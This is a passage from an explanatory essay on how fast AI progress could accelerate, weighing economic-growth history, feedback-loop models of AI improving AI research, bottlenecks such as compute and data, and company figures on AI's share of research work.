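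This works only if a richer economy also produces more of everything it needs, including people. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that it did for most of history. Better ideas produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and the loop broke. This would explain why von Foerster's forecast failed, and why income per person in the United States, which economists use to represent the most advanced economies, has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Research hasn't become faster in that time, although the number of researchers has grown enormously.

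Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, by restoring the loop. If machines could do all the work that people do, a richer economy could build more workers, who would produce more ideas. He put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent, multiplying a chance of over 30 percent that good enough AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then causes explosive growth. He thought stagnation was plausible too, because population growth is slowing and new ideas seem to be getting harder to find.

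Output that grows 30 percent a year doubles in about 2.6 years, so even Davidson's explosive growth is much slower than the one-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff.

### Three steps or one curve

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a series of steps, fitting world output over two million years with three periods of steady growth. Hanson adds the evolution of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier period.

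| Growth mode | Time for output to double | Faster than the one before by |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 145 to 250 times |

The last row is the most extreme forecast anyone has drawn from economic history, and it rests on three ratios. In the same paper, Hanson presents another model that fits the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time between 18 days and 4 years. The date when the next growth mode would begin is even less certain. If each mode had produced about as much growth as the ones before it, the next would have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

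Growth since then has not supported the model. It predicts that industry's own growth rate should take over around 2020, with output doubling every 6.3 years. According to Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

Roodman's smooth curve also fits recent history poorly. He tested it by fitting it to the data up to a certain date and simulating what came next. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high, so the nineteenth century looks more like a break with the past than the curve allows. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts, as if the acceleration had paused.

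The data from before 1500 may be too poor for choosing between these models. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found that one widely used set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Small errors in such estimates matter a great deal. Suppose historians estimate that the population grew from 200 million in the year 1 to 450 million in 1500, doubling about every 1,300 years. If the first figure was really 300 million, the doubling time would be about 2,600 years, and an apparent acceleration since ancient times could vanish.

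Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of a longer pattern, and that a single transition fits the evidence at least as well. A commenter on the essay agreed that the ancient data are bad but argued that they can't count against continuous acceleration either, and that a model with several separate steps should fit better because it has more adjustable parameters. The commenter added that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, the period with the best data, and that three modes of steady growth fit that period badly.

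Some evidence for the loop doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. Davidson cites the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another for thousands of years. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the loop predicts. With five regions, a perfect match would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in other ways, such as how many plants and animals people could domesticate.

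Garfinkel is right that the ancient data can't support a forecast, and the Industrial Revolution is enough to show that growth can rise a long way. On the estimates Davidson uses, world growth passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson says a naive extension of this pattern would bring growth to 30 percent within a few decades. But the first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second took about 500. If the third tenfold rise had been shorter than the second by the same proportion, growth would have reached 30 percent by about 1940.

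Economic growth rates have risen tenfold before, as much as the explosive-growth forecasts require. But they have never done so within a lifetime, let alone within a few years, so the historical trend alone doesn't justify expecting such a fast increase.

### What is AI like?

Economic history can't supply that reason without a decision about which part of it AI resembles. Each of the usual comparisons gives a different answer:

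| Comparison | What happened | Why AI might be similar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forty years before factories gained much from it | Firms have to reorganise before they benefit |
| Computer chips | Steady doubling every one or two years for decades | Many small improvements, each harder than the last |
| Nuclear weapons | Thousands of years of progress in one step | A new process crosses a threshold |
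| The Industrial Revolution | Growth rose about tenfold over several centuries | Machines replace a scarce kind of labour |
| Human evolution | Growth about 150 times faster than that of animal brains | A new kind of mind begins to build on its own discoveries |

These comparisons concern different things, so none is simply the right one. Electricity is a comparison for how quickly people put AI to use, chips and nuclear weapons for how quickly AI improves, and the two at the bottom for growth in everything people can do.

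Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is a good one for the first question, but extending it to the others assumes that AI will remain a tool that people use. Every earlier general-purpose technology made human thinking more effective without doing the thinking itself. It is also a mistake to reject a forecast just because it predicts a larger change than any in the record, since in 1700 that reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

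Human evolution includes the feature that interests believers in fast takeoff, a mind that can improve its own methods, but it is a single case. Evolution also wasn't selecting for technology, so large technological gains may have been available for millions of years before humans quickly made them. AI companies are trying to produce better AI, so they have probably left fewer easy gains unmade.

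The comparison also depends on how people build AI. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* includes one contributor's suggestion that advanced AI may be more like big ships or buildings than like lasers or nuclear weapons, because it will mostly be a larger version of something that already exists. Growth of that kind can still be abrupt, and the height of buildings was one of the jumpiest trends in AI Impacts' collection. The Egyptians went from small structures to a pyramid of 146 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. What people built often depended more on money and ambition than on the limits of their technology. A company that suddenly decided to spend ten times as much on a training run could similarly produce a jump without any feedback loop.

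### Chips that help to design chips

AI is one of several technologies that contribute to their own improvement. Engineers have used computers to design and test new chips for decades, so faster chips have helped produce still faster ones. People usually set all these comparisons aside because AI contributes to its own improvement, but if that were enough to cause runaway progress, computing should have shown it already.

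Better chips gave researchers better tools for designing the next chips, but this feedback loop did not make progress accelerate. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a rate that stayed roughly steady for decades. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) found that chip companies kept this up only by employing more and more researchers. Each researcher contributed less to the next doubling than the previous generation had, because far better tools did not make up for the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

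Chips are therefore the best single argument against treating self-improvement as new with AI. Engineers used chips to design better chips, and chips improved at a steady rate with a growing workforce.

The reply is that design software only did the calculations, while people still decided what to build and worked out why a design had failed. Suppose the human work takes 10 percent of the time on a research project and the machine work takes the other 90. Even if the machines become infinitely fast, the project can't go more than ten times faster, because the human part takes as long as before. If machines could do that part too, the limit would disappear, and a company could add researchers by buying more computers.

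Economic models give the same result. In one that Davidson discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, and growth stays high only if automation keeps spreading or becomes complete. Davidson also answers the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. His models include this difficulty but still predict explosive growth once AI can replace human workers, because the number of researchers then grows with the economy, in most versions fast enough to outweigh the difficulty.

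This reply is sound, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot, because it puts AI that only helps researchers, however much, in the same category as chips. Only AI that replaces researchers would restore the loop that Davidson thinks drove growth before 1880. He also warns that a single essential task that people can't or won't hand over could prevent explosive growth. Models of the whole economy can't show how much each improvement in AI would contribute to the next, since diminishing returns may be steeper or gentler in AI research than elsewhere.

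### Using more than one comparison

A forecast from history should first specify a measure, because the size of a jump depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons delivered thousands of years of progress at the earlier rate in explosive energy per unit of weight, but perhaps no improvement in cost. "Will AI take off?" is too vague to have a base rate, but several reference classes can be used to estimate the chance that world output will grow by more than 30 percent in some year before 2100. Those estimates differ greatly.

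The experts in a survey that Davidson cites were all 90 percent sure that growth per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. Davidson thinks their answers imply a probability far below 1 percent for explosive growth, although the survey didn't ask about it and showed them only data from the twentieth century. In Roodman's model, explosive growth is nearly certain, with a median date of 2043 for its first year and an 80 percent chance that it starts between 2034 and 2065. Davidson himself puts the probability of explosive growth at over 10 percent.

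Averaging these numbers hides how much the result depends on the weight given to each. Suppose one reader puts 95 percent of the weight on steady modern growth, which gives a 1 percent chance, and 5 percent on the long acceleration, which gives 99 percent. The result is about 6 percent. A second reader puts 30 percent of the weight on the acceleration and gets about 30 percent. The two can agree about every date and growth rate in history and differ only in how much they expect the future to resemble the years before 1880. It is better to report the range and the weights along with the average, because the weights are what others would want to dispute.

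Each weight also needs a cause to justify it. If firms have to redesign their work before they gain much from AI, that would explain why AI should follow electricity's timetable, and people can check it industry by industry. Calling AI a "general-purpose technology" doesn't explain it. Similarly, giving weight to the long acceleration requires believing that AI workers will take the place of the extra people whom economic growth used to produce. Someone who believes this should give the acceleration less weight while AI research still depends on human researchers, and more if companies begin to manage without them.

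## Is the feedback loop strong enough to make takeoff fast?

Whether AI research can accelerate itself depends on how much each improvement in AI contributes to the next. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate this. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They roughly estimate that the feedback loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be, but they think it is getting stronger.

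They avoid the better-known phrase "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Two of them explain in a note for METR that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

### Building the loop

An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another increases by 1 percent. If a bakery hires 1 percent more bakers and produces 0.5 percent more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers is 0.5.

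Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research, in which the number of discoveries per year depends on how many researchers there are and how much they already know. For AI, the measure of knowledge is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers need half as much compute to train an equally capable AI. By one measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier by giving researchers better tools, or harder because people find the easy ideas first.

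Suppose efficiency stands at 100 and a fixed team of researchers adds 10 a year, so it grows by 10 percent. Some years later it reaches 200. The growth rate at that point depends on the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to existing efficiency:

| Elasticity | Added per year at 200 | Growth rate | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 7% | Fizzling |
| 1 | 20 | 10% | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 28 | 14% | Accelerating |

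If the elasticity is below 1, progress fizzles, meaning that efficiency still rises every year but by a smaller and smaller percentage. At exactly 1, growth is steady and exponential. Above 1, each gain raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, which is why chip companies had to keep hiring researchers to maintain Moore's law. In studies of software and AI algorithms, the estimates have also been below 1.

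Those studies leave out the path that matters most for takeoff, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI can help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this path by multiplying the elasticities along it, then add the result to the elasticity in Jones's model. Suppose 1 percent more efficiency makes AI 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 percent. The path's strength is then 0.4. If the elasticity in Jones's model is 0.5, the total is 0.9 and progress slows down. If each 1 percent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent instead, the path's strength is 0.6, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates by itself.

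Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In this model, an explosion isn't guaranteed even if AI does all of the research, because the difficulty of making new discoveries could grow faster than the AI researchers' abilities.

### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three numbers so that they can use the existing data. This product, the loop strength, exceeds 1 exactly when the total does. In the example above, the totals of 0.9 and 1.1 correspond to loop strengths of 0.8 and 1.2.

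One of the three numbers is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency rises for each 1 percent of extra research effort. Efficiency, the number of researchers and the compute they use for experiments have all been roughly tripling every year, so the return is about 1.

Another is how much capabilities improve as efficiency rises. Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the compute used to train a model has typically added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, since it lets a company get twice as much out of the same chips. Their formula uses the equivalent figure of 6.5 points for each increase in compute by a factor of about 2.7.

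Hardly anyone has measured the last number, the increase in research effort from each extra point of capability, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it has to be for the loop to sustain itself. 1 × 6.5 × the unknown number has to exceed 1, so the unknown number has to exceed about 0.15. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and those points have to be enough to double research effort, which takes about 15 percent per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this test, Anthropic's loop would be self-sustaining if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

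They then estimate how much productivity the company has gained per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic surveyed its engineers, who reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The loop strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, and the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself.

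A loop strength of 0.6 still makes a large difference. Suppose that hiring more people and buying more chips produces one unit of progress. That progress improves AI, which adds another 0.6 units, which add 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 units. In the long run, AI research would progress 2.5 times as fast as it would with the extra people and chips alone. At a loop strength of 0.9, it would progress ten times as fast. Once loop strength reaches 1, acceleration no longer needs more people or chips. But AI companies are still buying chips rapidly, so a loop somewhat below 1 could also produce something that most people would call a fast takeoff.

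### How uncertain is 0.6?

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. The estimate comes from engineers judging their own work, and research depends on experiments that an engineer can't speed up by writing code faster. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers estimated their gains at 1.4 to 2 times.

The return to research could be higher than 1. The tripling of efficiency each year is an estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. One recent estimate for the whole training process is tenfold a year, which would make the return about 2. The table shows how the loop strength depends on these two inputs, with everything else unchanged:

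| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency rises tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 times | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Published estimates can therefore put the loop anywhere from far too weak to already self-sustaining. The 1.2 figure is probably too high, because research effort may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies had to increase effort much more than assumed to get the tenfold gain, the return to research is lower than 2.

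The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it depends on the assumption that a better algorithm is as good as more chips. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in pretraining had been about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and about 1.5 times a year for small ones. Some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may therefore depend on companies also training larger models, and those gains would shrink if compute stopped growing.

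The calculation also averages over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. Suppose the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight multiplied that by another 2.7. The overall gain is still about fourfold, but the loop strength is only about 0.3 in the first half and 0.8 in the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true loop strength to be rising in this way, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The two authors who wrote for METR call the calibration "very loose".

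### Why Naam gets a factor of five to ten

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction novelist, is one of the main critics of the idea that AI will soon run away. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam 2026), he argues that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and says he could be wrong. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam 2026), he calls the five-to-ten figure a "tentative calibration".

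Naam cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues in his chart of the loop's strength, so he seems to disagree with their numbers rather than their formula. If the loop is five to ten times too weak, its strength is 0.1 to 0.2. With the return to research and the 6.5 unchanged, each point of capability would add 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, instead of 9 percent. Over 16 points, AI would have made research 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times.

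Some of Naam's evidence concerns that size. He reports that OpenAI's use of AI per researcher, measured in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. Researchers may also have chosen better experiments, which the count would miss, but a 1.6-fold increase is hard to reconcile with a fourfold increase in research effort.

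Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to use spending to estimate the gain, and it leads to Naam's range if AI is still a small part of the research budget. A company that spends sensibly gets about the same benefit from the last dollar spent on staff, on experiments and on running AI. If 10 percent of its research budget goes to running AI, then 1 percent more AI work adds about 0.1 percent to total research effort. Older estimates imply that making a model one point more capable is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of it. One point would then add 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, and the loop would be five to ten times too weak. The 10 percent is an assumption, because no company publishes the share of its budget that goes to running AI. A larger share would make the loop proportionally stronger.

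The survey and the spending method can give different estimates for good reasons. Engineers who work four times as fast on their own tasks may still have to wait for experiments to finish, and the spending method accounts for that wait. But it assumes that companies already use as much AI as they should. If they have been slow to adopt it, their spending understates how much AI could add.

The spending method also shows how the loop would strengthen if AI took over more of the work. With a return to research of 1, the loop strength would be:

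| Share of research spending that goes to running AI | One point is worth 15% more copies | One point is worth 30% more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered a case like the one in the bottom row, in which AI can do all the work of improving AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. They found it plausible that progress would keep accelerating. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers can increase their own numbers by finding a better algorithm, because a company can then run more of them, or better ones, on the same hardware.

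So Naam could be right about the loop in 2026, and Eth and Davidson about the loop after automation. Naam rejects this compromise, arguing that returns would still diminish even if AI did all the research and coding, and the table partly supports him. If the return to research were 0.5 instead of 1, every figure in the table would be half as large, and even complete automation would leave the loop at or below the threshold. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Harder ideas lower the return to research, because a given increase in effort produces less progress, so a sceptic who has already lowered the return for this reason can't count it again as a separate obstacle.

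The loop's strength depends on how much of the research AI can do, and that is changing, so today's low figure is weak evidence that the loop will stay below 1. For a forecast of fast takeoff to be right, AI's share of research must rise a lot without the return to research falling much.

### How fast is a loop above 1?

A self-sustaining acceleration can still be slow. If algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year and the total elasticity in the model of Cunningham and colleagues is 1.1, the growth rate doubles only after efficiency has risen about a thousandfold, which takes about four and a half years. With a total elasticity of 1.5, it doubles after efficiency has risen fourfold, in about 11 months. Arguing only about whether the total elasticity exceeds 1 therefore leaves out much of what determines takeoff speed.

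If the total stays above 1 forever, efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date, as world output does in Roodman's model. That would take about nine years in the first example and less than two in the second. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He points out that these models neglect the generation time, which is the time it takes for one AI to help build a better one. Such growth is possible only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero.

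If the first generation takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into 24 months, as with the shrinking doublings in the *AI 2027* model. But if companies need at least a month to train and test a new model, each generation after the fourth takes a month, and only finitely many can happen by any given date.

Growth can still be extraordinary in that case. If AI's capability doubles in one month, quadruples in the next, grows eightfold in the month after that, and so on, it grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. Ord thinks people have neglected this kind of growth. Fast takeoff requires only very large improvements before the loop reaches some limit, so Ord's result is compatible with most fast-takeoff forecasts. But it does mean that forecasters should state how long they expect each generation to take. If it takes three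 months to train, test and begin using a new model, there are only four rounds of improvement in a year, and each would have to be large to compress decades of progress into that year.

### Experiments, judgement and data

The feedback loop can weaken as AI improves if something else that research needs becomes scarce. Compute for experiments is the most obvious candidate. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. If AI produced ten times as many ideas but the company had no more chips, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested.

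How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in their 2025 paper "Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" by studying how leading AI companies divided their resources between staff and compute as relative prices changed. In the basic version of their model, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, so a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an explosion. A second version accounts for experiments having to get larger as the best models do. In that version, research needs both researchers and compute, and extra researchers without extra compute would soon add little. We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the paper with Cunningham, which calls these results inconclusive.

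The sceptics' best reason to trust the pessimistic version is that small experiments may be misleading. If many algorithmic gains appear only in very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, AI researchers can't test the most valuable ideas on small models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only until algorithmic efficiency matches the company's compute. If compute is 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles the capability of the company's AI, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company buys more chips.

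They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones, which left little reason to look for the best way to use a fixed number of chips. If chips became the limit, researchers would look harder for ways to use them better, as university laboratories with small budgets already do. This is reasonable, but no one has tried it with a leading company's resources, so the argument is better evidence that rapid progress on fixed compute is possible than that it is likely.

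Compute can also grow. More capable AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and so for still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that adding this economic loop could make progress self-sustaining even if the software loop alone is too weak. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build data centres, which other people can obstruct. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

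Human judgement could become another bottleneck. AI may write the code for an experiment in minutes, but a person still has to decide which experiment is worth running, a skill researchers call taste. There is some evidence that AI is improving at this too. Anthropic compared the research decisions of people and Claude, and the best model in April 2026 made the better choice 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. But choosing the better of two options at one point in a project is easier than directing the project for months.

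The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks judgement will be only a temporary obstacle. Smith quotes his argument that AI research resembles mathematics, because computers can check the results in both fields and AI can practise thousands of times. Patel says that in such fields AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030. He doesn't generally dismiss AI's limitations, and says he has argued for the past year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic abilities to learn.

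The comparison with mathematics works better for some parts of AI research than for others. A computer can almost immediately check a proof or measure whether a program runs faster. But a company may have to train a very large model to find out whether a new design works at that scale. AI can't practise that thousands of times, so the shortage of compute also makes it harder for AI to develop the judgement to use compute well.

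*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) adds that AI does much worse on real research than on benchmarks. An extrapolation from benchmark scores suggested that by September the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 27 hours. Naam estimates from OpenAI's internal data that the real figure at the company was about 12 minutes. If so, a rise in benchmark scores adds much less to research effort than one might think. He admits that some of the tasks OpenAI's staff gave AI may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI. The gap is still large enough to justify preferring measurements of AI's contribution to research over benchmark scores.

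Running more copies of the same AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human enthusiasts also compete to train faster. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. People were still making progress, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take all the fruit they can reach and then gain very little by searching further. Naam likewise argues that large groups of agents mainly solve more problems at once and do much less to solve harder ones. These results count against forecasts that depend on running a million copies. They count less against the feedback loop itself, since a more capable model might find improvements that the old one couldn't.

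Data could also run short. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies can filter out bad text only once, and after that they need new material, such as tasks for models to practise on. AI could help create those tasks, and one study found that algorithmic progress has mostly let models learn more from the same data. A shortage is therefore less likely in programming, where a computer can generate and check exercises, than in work that a computer can't score.

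Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is already improving AI but doesn't think this will cause a fast takeoff. Lambert (2026) calls his view *Lossy self-improvement*, where "lossy" is an engineering term for a process that loses something each time it runs. He expects at least a year of rapid progress because AI coding assistants are making very difficult engineering problems manageable.

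Losses of this kind matter because the elasticities around a loop multiply. Suppose a gain passes through four stages and loses 15 percent at each, to slow experiments, unreliable code, poor choices and shortages of data. About half the gain is left at the end (0.85^4 ≈ 0.52). The loop can therefore be much weaker than it looked even if no single obstacle is large. But removing one loss also strengthens the whole loop, and AI companies are working on all of them, so Lambert's view depends on the losses lasting or new ones replacing them. Cunningham and colleagues don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

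### Spurts of progress

AI is likely to help with some parts of building AI much more than others. That could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

Suppose that training a model costs $100 million, half of it for work that AI can make more efficient and half for work that it can't. If AI repeatedly halves the cost of the work it can improve, the total falls to $75 million, then $62.5 million, then $56.3 million. Each halving takes the same skill, but the gain in overall efficiency drops from 33 percent to 20 percent and then to 11 percent. However good AI becomes at that work, the total can't fall below $50 million, so overall efficiency can at most double.

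A spurt can also end because AI approaches a natural limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its theoretical capacity, no amount of intelligence can make that program more than twice as fast on that chip. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with questions that take many resources to answer, such as which new design to use for the next model. A company could therefore report spectacular gains from AI research without being at the start of a takeoff. But if AI then learns to do the work that was holding progress back, a new spurt of progress begins, and a series of spurts close together would be hard to tell from continuous acceleration.

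### Narrow and broad capabilities

The feedback loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which determine how much AI can do in the rest of the economy. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad capabilities. AI could keep getting better at making itself more efficient while its ability to run a business or treat patients improved at the same pace as before.

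Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in narrow capabilities more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities. One possible reason is that each new improvement in algorithms helps broad skills less than the last. If efficiency doubles twice as often, but each doubling improves those skills only half as much as before, they don't improve any faster. A company also can't generate ten years' experience of managing a factory the way it generates programming exercises.

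A narrow acceleration would still have large effects. Many parts of mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so AI would probably advance quickly in those fields too, and perhaps in parts of chemistry, while progressing slowly on work that is harder to check. Williams would be right that self-improvement is imminent but wrong that superintelligence in the usual sense is. Williams's third claim, that transformation is imminent, would be doubtful.

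Narrow progress could also become broad. An AI good only at research might discover a way for models to learn new skills from very little experience, or to keep learning while they work, which would close much of the gap between narrow and broad capability. People who expect a fast takeoff are in effect betting that AI researchers will find such a method soon after they surpass human ones. No one knows how hard it is to find, and current estimates of loop strength, which rely on benchmark scores, don't measure that difficulty.

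## Is AI progress accelerating because of AI?

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, and in November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of how AI's contribution has affected the pace of progress at Anthropic. Such figures are easy to misread. Arvind Narayanan argued in September 2026 that delegating tasks to AI, automating whole processes, faster progress and an intelligence explosion are separate steps. A researcher can have AI write the code for an experiment but still spend the day checking it. A company can automate its experiments and still wait months for a training run. Progress can also double in speed once and then stay at the new pace.

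### Handing over tasks

Staff at the leading companies delegate a great deal of work to AI. According to Infobae, Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

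OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed. When researchers gave them tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help in October, compared with 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

These percentages describe the tasks researchers chose to hand over. The doubling understates the agents' improvement if people now trust them with harder tasks, and overstates it if people have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at. Longer tasks also tend to need more supervision. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed needed at least one human intervention.

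Benchmarks suggest that models can complete much longer tasks than internal company data shows, as Naam found for OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models, and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Hours of AI work are also a poor measure of research. OpenAI's agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the company has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

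### More code, but how much more research?

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more research that represents.

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, which also includes thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. Kwa assumed that coding took up half of the job before AI and that AI helped only with coding. He used a Cobb-Douglas function, economists' usual starting point when a product needs more than one input. The function raises each input to the power of its share, here one half, and multiplies the results. Eight times as much code therefore gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research per researcher.

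The overall gain changes little under other assumptions about how code and thinking combine. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers would spend less of their time coding and more of it thinking. For them to produce eight times as much code in less time, AI must have made coding about 23 times as fast, and the overall gain would be a factor of 2.75. If code can largely replace other work, researchers would code nearly all day, so a fourfold speedup would be enough to produce the same amount of code, and the overall gain would be a factor of 3.07.

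Kwa's best guess is a little lower, about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with code where mistakes do more harm. AI-assisted code may also be wordier. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check.

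Research also needs compute, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute. If researchers are 2.8 times as productive, research and development goes about 1.8 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Eight times as much code therefore makes research less than twice as fast, even before adjusting for wordy or useless code.

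Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. A reader replying to Kwa on LessWrong described a team that could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because Anthropic was describing the whole company's progress and he was estimating its researchers' productivity.

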